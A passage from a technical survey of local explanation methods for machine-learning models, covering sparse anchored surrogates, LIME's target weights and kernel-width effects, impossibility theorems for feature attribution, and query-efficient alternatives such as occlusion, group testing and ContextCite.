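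In tests, the penalty made little difference. Luo and colleagues allowed each black-box method 6,000 queries to the image classifier VGG-19 for each of 500 photographs. Their own method used patches of 8 by 8 pixels as features. They then covered the highest-ranked parts of each photograph until the top class changed. When they covered pixels with black, their method needed 5.6% of the image covered with the penalty and 6.2% without it, compared with 5.9% for KernelSHAP and 11.1% for LIME. When they used the average color, KernelSHAP needed the least, at 7.4%, compared with 11.6% for their method with the penalty and 11.8% without it. For all four ways of covering pixels, the penalized and unpenalized versions were within about one standard error of each other. VGG-19's usual input size gives 784 patches, so 6,000 queries may have been enough without a penalty. They also set L by a rule of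 thumb, because the theorem's value is often too cautious.

### A sparse surrogate that matches the prediction

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, limit the number of features directly. Their work extends *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025), by the same researchers. Each feature is a statement such as "income is at least $65,000", coded as +1 if true and −1 if false. Removing a feature means switching it to the opposite value. The model's output f lies between −1 and 1, and the surrogate is w·z, the sum of each weight times its feature. Two rules restrict the weights:

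- **Sparsity:** at most K weights are nonzero. The constant counts as one of them, so a list of five may contain only four features.
- **Anchoring:** w·x = f(x), so the surrogate is exactly right at the input being explained.

Suppose a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. A two-feature explanation might attribute −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. These contributions add up to the actual rate of 8%, as anchoring requires.

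Altered inputs keep each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). This is GLIME-BINOMIAL's rule with σ in place of 1/σ², so here a larger σ means a closer neighborhood. Koriche and colleagues measure an explanation in two ways:

- **Fidelity error** is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all altered inputs. It measures how well the surrogate predicts the model.
- **Relevance error** is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those altered inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value as x. It measures how firmly the explanation pins down the prediction. For a classifier, it is the share of these inputs that the model puts in a different class.

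Unless weights cancel, the surrogate gives an input the same value as x only when the input keeps every listed feature. The relevance error then depends on which features are listed, but not on their weights.

Relevance also differs from influence, because relevance error favors features that hold the output near the prediction and can penalize a strong feature that pulls the output away from it. For the review "superb film, weak ending", suppose the model's output, rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, is 0.2 for the full text, 0.8 without "weak", −0.8 without "superb" and 0 without either. With all masks equally likely, the best anchored surrogate with two words gives "superb" a weight of 0.5 and "weak" a weight of −0.3. Its relevance error is zero, because the output never changes while both words stay. For a one-word list, the relevance errors are 0.045 for "superb", 0.0875 for "film" and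 0.125 for "weak". "Weak" therefore scores worse than "film", which has no effect on the output.

The two errors are linked by the inequality

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^K × fidelity error

The proof uses the altered inputs that count towards relevance. On these inputs, the surrogate's value is w·x, which anchoring makes equal to f(x), so its prediction error is the difference between f(z) and f(x). These inputs include every input that keeps all the listed features, which happens with probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−K). The average error over these inputs is therefore at most the overall average error divided by that probability.

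The inequality guarantees that an explanation with a good fit is relevant. However, a highly relevant explanation may fit poorly elsewhere in the neighborhood, so a search for good fit may miss it.

### Why the best list is hard to find

To minimize relevance error directly, the explainer has to choose among C(d, K) sets of features and, for each set, average the model's output over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that this problem is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that requires searching for a good candidate and solving a counting problem to check each one. No one expects a fast method that solves every case, even with full access to the network.

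The proof starts from the problem, known to be hard, of deciding whether some of a logical formula's variables can be fixed so that most settings of the others make it true. It builds a network whose best short explanation would reveal the answer. Listing the other variables must not improve the explanation, so the construction replaces each of them with K + 1 copies and uses only whether the number of true copies is odd or even. A list of K features always leaves at least one copy of each variable free, and that copy alone can switch the count between odd and even, so the listed copies reveal nothing about the variable.

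Related explanations that list features without weights are also hard to optimize. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) report that an efficient method for finding small sets of features that fix the prediction with high probability is unlikely to exist, even for decision trees. They give an efficient method for linear models by relaxing the requirement. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how hard the problem is for a typical trained network.

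### Exact search with an integer program

Koriche and colleagues minimize the fidelity error instead, because sampling can estimate it. What remains is the search for the best K features, which they hand to a mixed-integer program:

1. Draw n altered inputs and query the model on each.
2. Give every feature a switch that is 0 or 1. A weight must be zero if its switch is 0 and may lie between −1 and 1 if it is 1.
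3. Allow at most K switches to be 1, and require w·x = f(x).
4. Minimize the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over the sample.

A solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives a lower limit on the error. It then fixes switches one at a time and discards every branch whose lower limit is above the best error found so far. When no branches are left, it has proved that no other solution has a lower error on the sample.

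The next question is how well a fit on the sample carries over to the whole neighborhood. Because each of the K weights is at most 1 in size, the surrogate's value lies between −K and K. The loss is therefore at most (K + 1)²/4, and its slope is at most (K + 1)/2. A standard theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − η, every allowed explanation satisfies

fidelity error ≤ error on the sample + K(K + 1)√(2 ln(2d)/n) + ((K + 1)²/4)√(2 ln(2/η)/n)

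Koriche and colleagues round K(K + 1) up to (K + 1)², require the last two terms to add up to at most ε, and use the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The result is

n ≥ ((K + 1)⁴/(4ε²)) × (16 ln(2d) + ln(2/η))

For K = 5, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the first factor is 1,296/0.04 = 32,400 and the second is 84.8 + 3.7 = 88.5, which gives about 2.9 million queries. Without the two rounding steps, about 1.5 million would be enough. The bound doesn't depend on σ and grows slowly with d, rising to 4.1 million for 1,000 features.

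The guarantee for relevance is weaker because the inequality multiplies ε by (1 + e^(−σ))^K. With K = 5 and σ = 1, an allowance of 0.1 in fidelity becomes 0.48 in relevance, where the maximum is 1. Reducing the relevance allowance to 0.1 takes about 66 million queries.

### Hard thresholding and the cost of locality

Integer programs can take exponential time, so Koriche and colleagues also adapt a faster method, iterative hard thresholding:

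1. Start with the constant equal to f(x) and every other weight at zero.
2. Move all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error on the sample fastest.
3. Replace the result with the closest set of weights that has at most K nonzero entries and satisfies the anchoring rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. In their experiments, they did so 5,000 times.

Keeping the K largest weights in step 3 isn't always right. Suppose three features are all coded +1, their weights after step 2 are 1, 0.9 and −0.8, and step 3 must keep two weights and make them add up to 0.2. Keeping the two largest means lowering each by 0.85, but the first and third already add up to 0.2. A known greedy algorithm finds the closest weights that meet the constraints, exactly and quickly.

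The convergence proof needs a sample that clearly shows how the error changes with the weights. This is harder in a close neighborhood, where the altered inputs may rarely switch a feature, leaving it with a variance of only 1/cosh²(σ/2). To estimate that variance to within a fixed percentage, the proof needs a sample size that grows with the inverse square of the variance, or cosh⁴(σ/2).

| σ | Features switched | Variance of a feature | Sample needed for thresholding, relative to σ = 0 | Relevance factor for K = 5 |
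|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.79 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.18 | 31 | 1.3 |

A closer neighborhood thus makes a good fit a better guarantee of relevance but requires more queries. Koriche and colleagues note that the fourth power is not tight. For a misfit of fixed size, the variance of a fitted weight grows only as cosh²(σ/2), which is 5.5 at σ = 3.

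The proof also treats the constant as one more feature that switches at random. A true constant never switches, and it violates one of the proof's conditions whenever σ is above zero. At σ = 1, the quantity restricted by that condition is 0.29 for the constant, but it must be at least 0.74. The theorem therefore has to be repaired if the surrogate has a constant.

Even as stated, the guarantee is very loose. The bound is the error of the integer program's solution multiplied by 1 + 81K cosh²(σ/2) and then by the relevance factor. For K = 5 and σ = 1, these two factors multiply to about 2,500. The fidelity error would have to be below 0.0004 for the bound to fall under 1, the largest possible relevance error, and it was not that low on any dataset in the experiments. In practice, the method did almost as well as exact search.

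### Tests on 16 datasets

Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 public datasets, half for classification and half for regression. Converting the columns to true-or-false features gave values of d from 12 to 1,652. They compared their two methods with LIME and with MAPLE, which fits a random forest to the model and weights each sample by how often the forest groups it with x. They explained ten predictions per dataset with K = 5, σ = 1 and n = 5,000, giving every method the same sample.

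Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that LIME and MAPLE were not designed to satisfy anchoring. LIME's output differed from f(x) in all 160 cases, with the average gap ranging from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets. MAPLE's output differed in 84% of cases. MAPLE is excluded from the relevance comparison because it doesn't limit the number of features. It used a single coefficient on one dataset and an average of about 600 on another.

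The table gives the average errors on fresh samples for eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | d | Relevance, integer program | Relevance, thresholding | Relevance, LIME | Fidelity, integer program | Fidelity, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
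| California Housing | 32 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 | 0.227 | 0.190 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

LIME's relevance error was higher than the integer program's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a typical ratio of 1.3. The spread between predictions was often as large as the averages, but the direction of the difference hardly varied. LIME had better fidelity on 14 datasets. Its fidelity advantage correlated closely with how far it missed f(x), at 0.92, which makes sense because a surrogate without the anchoring rule has more freedom to fit the rest of the neighborhood.

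More queries didn't close the relevance gap. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied n, their methods did better with 100 queries than LIME did with 100,000. They attribute this to LIME's lack of an anchor. But barring exact cancellations, relevance error depends only on which features a method lists, so a wrong value at x can't raise it directly. LIME must have listed features that do less to keep the prediction from changing. One likely reason is that anchoring tends to select features that support the prediction, while LIME also lists strong features that oppose it, like "weak" in the review. LIME's features may therefore have been just as influential.

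Many of the altered inputs were also impossible. The researchers split each numerical column into four ranges and made each range a separate feature, which the sampling switches on or off independently. A house can therefore fall into two age ranges at once, or into none. At σ = 1, a given column falls into exactly one range in about 40% of altered inputs. California Housing has eight such columns, so only about three of its 5,000 altered inputs describe a possible house.

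The two new methods differ in running time. Thresholding, run on a graphics processor, took 0.06 to 0.14 seconds on every dataset. The integer program, run on ordinary processors, took about 0.09 seconds on Credit Approval but often reached its 120-second limit on larger problems. It proved its solution optimal in all 100 cases with d up to 69, but in only two of the 60 with d of 149 or more. MAPLE took 58 seconds on the largest dataset. Thresholding's fidelity error matched the integer program's to three decimal places on 12 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the rest.

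### When would a guarantee cover the list?

An explanation can have a small error in its weights or predictions even when its list of influential features is wrong. In the review, the weights 0.5 for "superb", −0.35 for "weak" and 0.05 for "film" satisfy anchoring and have a relevance error of zero, although "film" has no effect. Their fidelity error is 0.0025, the same as for the correct pair of words. Listing all four words would also give a relevance error of zero.

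Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, give a guarantee of the same kind for methods like MAPLE, which reuse one dataset for all their explanations. It limits the prediction error on new data and is strongest when the neighborhoods of different inputs overlap heavily. It also does not cover which features an explanation lists.

The image method lacks a condition that sets a minimum jump size. As with approximate Lasso weights, a cut-off gives exactly the right outlines if every true jump is more than twice the largest possible error. Identifying the regions with a weight of zero would still require the constant m.

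For anchored surrogates, one sufficient condition is a minimum weight. A step in the thresholding proof shows that two anchored explanations with errors F₁ and F₂ on the same sample differ in their weights by at most

√(8(F₁ + F₂)/α)

where α is about 0.74 at σ = 1, leaving aside the problem with the constant. If every nonzero weight in one explanation is larger than this, the other must include all the same features. With the errors on California Housing, the smallest weight would have to exceed 0.66. On Adult it would have to exceed 1.8, although the integer program allows no weight above 1. Only models that are close to linear in a few features can pass this test.

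A more direct condition is based on the gap between the best list and all others. If sampling changes every fidelity error by at most ε, and every other list of K features has a true error at least 2ε above the best one, then exact search finds the best list. The general sample bound can require very many queries to guarantee this. For example, if a model is exactly linear in five of 100 features, with a smallest weight of 0.2 and σ = 1, leaving out the weakest feature raises the fidelity error by only about 0.008. The bound requires roughly 460 million queries to rule out an error of that size, whereas least squares would recover all the weights from 100 independent queries because this model has no misfit.

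An integer program can compare the best feature list with the second best on the actual sample. After finding the best list, the explainer adds a constraint that excludes that exact set and solves again. If the second list fits almost as well, the queries are not enough to determine which features belong in the explanation. If it fits clearly worse, the first list is well determined for that K and that way of altering inputs, provided the solver has proved both solutions optimal.

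## Does a selected feature really influence the model?

With unlimited queries, an explainer's weights would equal the target weights, and every run would list the same features. The list could still mislead, because a target weight averages the model's behaviour over many altered inputs, while a reader usually cares about one particular input or the model as a whole. How well that average reflects either one depends on the model, how the explainer draws its masks and what it puts in place of a removed feature.

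### What the weights converge to

For a very wide kernel, a target weight of tabular LIME is the average output with the column kept minus the average output with it replaced. Garreau and von Luxburg's general formula simplifies to the same difference for every kernel width, except that the averages weight each altered row by its closeness weight π. As in their convergence theorem, the model must be bounded and the fit must have no penalty or feature selection. The columns must also be continuous, and the input must lie inside the range of the data given to LIME.

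If the model ignores a column, the two averages are equal, so the column's weight is zero. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, each weight depends only on its own column's function. If the model is linear, each weight is proportional to that column's coefficient. Garreau and Mardaoui found a similar result for images, and Mardaoui and Garreau found an approximate one for text. Both papers make the same assumptions about boundedness, penalty and selection.

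| Data | Target weight for a linear model | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | coefficient × (mean of the column in the input's range − average of its means in the other ranges) | none; holds for any kernel width |
| Images | sum over the patch's pixels of coefficient × (original value − replacement value) | none; holds for any kernel width |
| Text | about 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF score | very wide kernel, many distinct words, no word dominating |

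A word's TF-IDF score is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. The factor 1.36 appears because the models in the analysis rescale each text's scores to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest.

Each weight is proportional to its column's coefficient, but each column has its own factor, so the weights may not rank the columns by their coefficients. In the earlier example of columns spread from −10 to 10 and split into four ranges, the factor was 3.33 for a value just above zero, but it is 10 in the top range. A column with coefficient 1 and a value in the top range therefore outranks a column with coefficient 2 and a value just above zero. For a value just below zero the factor is −3.33, so a tiny change that moves the value across zero reverses the sign of the weight, although the model's slope stays the same. A positive weight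 means that the value's range gives higher outputs on average than the other ranges do, which can be true even if raising the value would lower the output.

Tabular LIME has the same target weights for any two inputs whose values fall in the same range in every column, even if the model's outputs for them are very different.

### Ranges and tree-like models

Decision trees divide the inputs into rectangular boxes and give one output per box. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the target weights for a single box, and the weights for a whole tree are sums of these.

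One example is a model with two input columns, each divided into four ranges, that outputs 1 when both columns fall in particular ranges and 0 otherwise. For an input where the output is 1, LIME gives each column a weight of 0.32 at the default kernel width. For an input whose first column is in the required range but whose second is far outside it, the output is 0, and changing the first column alone leaves it at 0. LIME still gives the first column a weight of 0.23.

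This happens because LIME's closeness weight depends on how many columns have changed range, not on how far their values have moved. Rows in the distant box differ from the input in only one column, so LIME treats them as close. Garreau and von Luxburg regard such weights as artefacts. They found the same pattern in models built from Gaussian bumps, and suggest that a distance based on the actual values might help.

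They also note that the artefacts fade when there are many columns, because accidental alignment becomes rare, but this holds only for boxes that restrict many columns. If a tree with ten columns splits on only two of them, the other eight drop out of the formula and the artefact stays about as large as it would be with two columns.

### Exactly one of two words

A classifier might output 1, for "negative", when a review contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. Either word alone suggests a negative review, but "not bad" is mild praise. In this example, the review being explained contains both words, so the classifier outputs 0.

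Suppose each mask keeps every word independently with probability q, and all queries count equally. With "not" kept, the output is 1 if "bad" is missing, which has probability 1 − q. With "not" removed, the output is 1 if "bad" is kept, which has probability q. The target weight of "not" is the difference:

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

By symmetry, "bad" has the same weight. At q = 0.5, both weights are zero, although the output depends only on these two words. Neither more queries nor a better rule for selecting features from a linear fit can help, because each word on its own is uncorrelated with the output. At q = 0.9, each weight is −0.8. The negative sign is right for this review, since deleting either word would make the classifier label it negative.

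Changing the classifier's rule gives a useful comparison. The last column shows how much the output falls when one of the words is removed from the full review.

| The output is 1 if the text contains | Weight of each word | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one of the words | 1 − 2q | 0.50 | 0 | −0.80 | −1 |
| both words | q | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
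| at least one of the words | 1 − q | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

None of these weights is a mistake. At q = 0.25, the surrogate describes the model's behavior on texts that have lost most of their words, and at q = 0.9 it describes the model's behavior on texts close to the original. A weight's meaning depends on the sampling distribution, so a reader who doesn't know q can't interpret the weight. As q approaches 1, the weights approach the effects of removing individual words.

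At q = 0.5, the rules "both" and "at least one" produce identical feature weights, yet removing either word from the full review changes the output completely under "both" and not at all under "at least one". The surrogate's constant differs, at −0.25 for "both" and 0.25 for "at least one", but a list of features leaves it out. Shapley values don't separate the two rules either. They equal the weights averaged over all q from 0 to 1, which gives 0.5 for these two rules and 0 for "exactly one".

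The quality of the fit gives some warning of interactions. For "exactly one" at q = 0.5, the surrogate predicts 0.5 for every mask and explains none of the variation in the output. At q = 0.9 it explains 78%, and for "both" at q = 0.5 it explains two thirds. Interactions like these also caused the error floor in Karakaya and Ercetin's curvature experiment. A poor fit doesn't show which features interact, so finding them takes a method that searches for interactions.

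LIME's default settings shift these weights a little. For an image with 60 patches, the weights for "exactly one" are about −0.03. For a long text, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give weights of about −0.27 at the default kernel width and close to zero for a very wide kernel.

When a prediction needs many features at once, each of them can look unimportant. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright. If LIME replaces removed patches with black and uses a wide kernel, each of the m patches that the shape overlaps gets a weight of about 1/2^(m−1). With five patches, each weight is about 0.06, although blacking out any one of these patches changes the output from 1 to 0. A patch that contains only a sliver of the shape still counts toward m, so it gets the same weight as the others and halves theirs.

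### Why the kernel width can change the sign

Narrowing the kernel has much the same effect as raising q. In a table with four ranges per column, LIME leaves each column in its range with probability 1/4, but the closeness weights favour less altered rows. The effective probability is

q = 1/(1 + 3e^(−1/(2ν²)))

where ν is the kernel width. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two columns is in its original range, and the table has ten columns. At the default width of 2.74, q is 0.26 and each weight is 0.47. The weight reaches zero at a width of 0.67, and at a width of 0.5 it is −0.42. The model and the input are the same throughout.

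The sign of a feature's weight can also depend on LIME's kernel width when the model is a real one. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, on wine data and plotted LIME's weights for four columns against the kernel width. One of the weights changed sign. In Mardaoui and Garreau's text example, the weight of the word "came" changed sign between widths of about 0.1 and 0.2, not far below the default of 0.25.

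As the kernel narrows, the weights in Garreau and von Luxburg's formula approach the average effect of replacing one column while the others stay in their ranges. For a linear model, the kernel width cancels out. Garreau and von Luxburg say instead that all the weights go to zero as the kernel narrows, which is part of why they recommend wide kernels. The zeros in their plot probably come from the ridge penalty, which they kept in the experiments.

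The kernel width also does not affect the target weights of any other model that is a sum of one function per column. So if a weight changes with the width by more than sampling error, some columns must interact. This test needs no new queries, because the width changes only how much each existing query counts. Very narrow kernels leave few effective queries, so the comparison works best at moderate widths.

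The result for linear models depends on how the explainer measures closeness. In their earlier analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg measured it on the columns' actual values instead of on the masks. They explained the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two coefficients are equal in size. At a kernel width of 1, the target weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the explanation no longer included the second column.

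### Features that can stand in for each other

The simplest case of redundancy is a rule that requires at least one of two words. When both are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction. LIME still gives both a positive weight because its masks often remove one word, and the prediction then depends on the other.

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed a small decision tree with the same property. It outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review that contains all three words, their formulas for a very wide kernel give LIME coefficients of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. They consider this a success, since LIME finds the three words the tree uses and gives the rest almost no weight. They are right if the reader wants to know what the tree relies on. But deleting any one of the three words leaves the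 output at 1, so no single word tipped the decision. A reader looking for the word that did would be given three.

### What replaces a removed feature

The formula for images contains the difference between the original pixels and their replacements. If a patch already looks like its replacement, its weight is zero no matter how much the model relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this on a handwritten digit, using a linear model whose largest coefficients were in the lower right corner. The patch there was already black, and LIME used black as the replacement, so the patch got a weight of zero.

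By default, LIME replaces an image patch with the patch's own average colour, which can make it miss patches that influence the model. The segmentation step groups pixels of similar colour, so averaging them may change very little. If a patch is perfectly uniform, the altered image is identical to the original, and LIME gives the patch no weight, whatever the model. Averaging a textured patch can also leave the output unchanged, as it does when a linear model gives every pixel in the patch the same coefficient. For example, if a model adds up the brightness inside a rectangle, LIME would give zero weight to every patch that lies wholly inside the rectangle, even though the model uses those patches.

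Black or grey replacements avoid this problem, but a model may react to the replacement patch itself as well as to the loss of what it covered. The weight combines the two reactions. An explanation should therefore state which replacement was used, because it shows only that a patch matters compared with that replacement, such as black or the patch's average colour.

### Altered inputs that could never occur

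Suppose a table has two columns, A and B, that are always either both high or both low in real data. One model outputs 1 when A is high, a second when B is high, and a third when both are high. All three models give the same output on every real row. LIME draws each column independently, so it also queries the models on rows where A is high and B is low. If both columns are high in the input and the masks keep each one half the time, the target weights for A and B are 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the third.

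This is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses the postcode column or only a column that correlates with it. It is less useful to someone who cares only about real applicants, because the differences between the weights come entirely from rows that no applicant could produce. These rows count in the average even though they may also lie far from a trained model's training data, where its outputs can be erratic.

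Drawing realistic rows can lead an explainer to credit features that the model ignores. If B follows A whenever A changes, the output of a model that uses only A will also vary with B, and an explainer that measures one column at a time will credit B with A's effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that Shapley values computed from realistic replacements can give large scores to such unused features. A nonzero weight indicates that the model uses a feature when the draws are independent, but not when they are realistic.

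### Two theorems about attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues ask how much a feature's score reveals about the model near the input. The user has two hypotheses about what happens when one feature moves by up to δ, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and must choose. The main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
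- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. For such methods, the theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

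Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second. Each is calculated for the worst-case model that fits the corresponding hypothesis. The specificity and sensitivity of a coin flip also add up to 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

This follows from a second theorem, which shows that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. For example, suppose two loan models depend only on income, and both output 0.6 for the applicant's income of $50,000 and 0.2 for a baseline income of zero. Around $50,000, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. Linearity gives every other feature a score of zero, so by completeness income must score 0.4 in both models. The score measures how far the output is above the baseline output and contains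 no information about the slope around $50,000. When the baseline is a whole dataset, the model's average output over that dataset replaces the 0.2, and the model's behaviour far from the applicant can move that average to any value.

The proof requires a feature with a continuous range of values and some baseline inputs outside the interval of interest. The class of models must also be flexible enough to fit any chosen pattern near the input and straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and a linear model's scores do reveal its slope.

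The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold even for the worst model in the class, so it doesn't show that scores are useless for typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about typical networks. One is a calculation for the simple family axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. If x averages zero over the baseline and xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the score and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign in at least 28% of cases.

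A set of experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. For each of 20 test inputs per network, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model responded. They then used SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores to predict whether raising the feature helped more than lowering it, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every test.

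Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published example of this misreading, a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to criteria that are simply on or off, but the same misreading is possible with the "exactly one" rule, where both features have a Shapley value of zero even though switching either one off changes the result completely.

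### Does LIME fall under the theorem?

As stated, the theorem doesn't cover LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that lack the required properties. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the tabular version lacks completeness because all inputs whose features fall in the same ranges share one surrogate, and its value can't match the model's output for each of them.

The same argument applies to LIME's target weights, however. For a model that depends on one column, the tabular target weight is the average output inside the input's range minus the average output in the other ranges. The output can rise or fall near the input while its behaviour elsewhere keeps that difference fixed. As long as the interval of interest doesn't cover everything LIME samples, two models with opposite slopes can have identical target weights, so a test based on those weights can't be guaranteed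 to beat guessing either. For masks that only keep or delete words, the rules "both" and "at least one" already illustrate the problem.

Image LIME can also resemble Integrated Gradients, which the theorem does cover. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth models, LIME's weights are similar to Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. They compared the two methods' top five patches on 1,000 photographs for each of three large image networks. The average Jaccard index was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for random choice.

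LIME did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular experiments, as did the model's plain gradient. They attribute this to the tasks being local. But their version of LIME added normally distributed noise to the input and fitted a ridge regression without a constant to the raw feature values, using no masks or ranges. The results are therefore little evidence about the LIME library's tabular explanations. On images, this version was close to guessing, which is unsurprising because it used 100 queries to estimate a weight for every pixel, and even the smallest images have 784 pixels.

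### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and query the model about it. They take the question of whether a feature is spurious, meaning one that should have no effect. Does the output change by at least ε when the feature rises by up to δ, or not at all? They assume that the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. A bump of height ε must then have a certain width, so enough queries will hit it. Their test draws n random values in the interval and reports an effect if any of them changes the output. It never raises a false alarm, and they give its probability of finding a real effect as

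1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ten features that may change together, with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the calculated chance of finding an effect with roughly 20,000 queries is more than 90%.

That figure is too optimistic, because the proof assumes that the whole width of the bump lies inside the interval. If the peak is at the edge for every feature, half the width is lost each time, and ten features would need about 22 million random queries. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature solves this problem, because it leaves no gap wide enough to hide a bump of this height. For ten features, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries are therefore enough to determine with certainty whether there is such a bump. For a single feature, three queries are enough, plus one for the original input. The number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and Bilodeau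 and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries avoids this in the worst case.

Many questions that people bring to a sparse explanation take much less computation to answer. Occlusion needs only two model queries to show whether deleting one word would change a given prediction. It doesn't fit a surrogate, so there is no kernel width to choose and no error from a poor fit.

It is harder to tell whether the model uses the word at all. If two queries differ only in that word and their outputs differ, the model uses it. Removing the word from the full review shows this immediately when the rule is "exactly one" or "both", but not when it is "at least one", because the other word is still there. With pairs that start from random masks keeping half the words, each pair exposes the "at least one" rule half the time, so four pairs find it in 94% of cases. Equal outputs prove that the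 model ignores the word only if the pairs cover every possible mask or, as with the grid, a known limit on the model rules out the cases in between.

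## Can better-chosen queries find features and their interactions?

LIME draws its masks at random, but an explainer can also use planned queries. The simplest plan is occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. It needs d + 1 queries for d features, so a text of 98 sentences takes 99. If the model is deterministic, occlusion measures every removal effect exactly.

Removing one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other, such as two sentences that both answer a question. It also can't show how effects combine. In the four-word review, adding the removal effects of "superb" (−0.50) and "weak" (+0.30) to the original 0.60 predicts 0.40 with both words gone, but the model returns 0.50. Checking every pair among 98 sentences would take another 4,753 queries, and checking every triple would take another 152,096.

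Removing one feature at a time is also sensitive to random noise. If each answer has noise of variance v, the estimated effect of a single removal has variance 2v, because it is the difference between two answers. A balanced set of 100 masks, in which each feature is kept half the time and no two features are correlated, can estimate the effects of 99 features with a variance of 4v/100 each. That is 50 times smaller for the same number of queries, because every query contributes to every estimate. The advantage shrinks when the effects aren't additive, because the misfit then acts as extra noise.

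### Removing features in groups

Group testing looks for a few unusual items among many by testing items in groups. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Dorfman, who noted that the army could find soldiers with syphilis in fewer tests by pooling blood samples and testing further only when a pool was positive.

Suppose five of 1,024 features matter and their effects add up. The explainer queries the original input, the input with everything removed, and the input with the first 512 features removed. Subtraction then gives the joint effect of the other 512. The explainer drops groups with no effect and splits the rest, using one query per split. No level of splitting has more than five active groups, so the ten levels take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 × 5 = 42 queries. Including the first two queries, the search takes at most 44, while removing features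 one at a time takes 1,025. Doubling the number of features adds one level and at most five queries. For k influential features among d, the total is close to k log₂(d/k), which is about 38 in this example.

The search assumes that effects within a group don't cancel. If one feature adds 0.3 and another subtracts 0.3, a group containing both seems inactive, and the explainer drops them. Shuffling the features and starting again helps, because two given features land in different halves about half the time. Seven shuffles have a 99% chance of separating them at least once.

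Redundancy also breaks the search. Removing a group that contains both copies of an answer changes the output, but once a split separates the copies, removing either half has no effect. Querying both halves can at least reveal the contradiction, but it roughly doubles the number of queries, to at most 86 in this example.

Planning each query around earlier answers saves less than one might expect. With random masks, the Lasso threshold for finding five influential features among 1,024 is about 75 queries, which can all run at once. Splitting, which uses earlier answers to choose each query, needs ten successive rounds.

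### Which sentences did a language model use?

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random masks and the Lasso to find the parts of a context that led a language model to its response. The context might be a news article or a set of documents, and the features are usually its sentences. Each mask keeps each sentence with probability one half. The query returns the probability p that the model would produce a given statement from the response, given only the remaining text. ContextCite converts p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits the Lasso to these values, weighting all queries equally. The method is close to the 2016 version of LIME without the kernel. The same queries can be used for every statement in the response.

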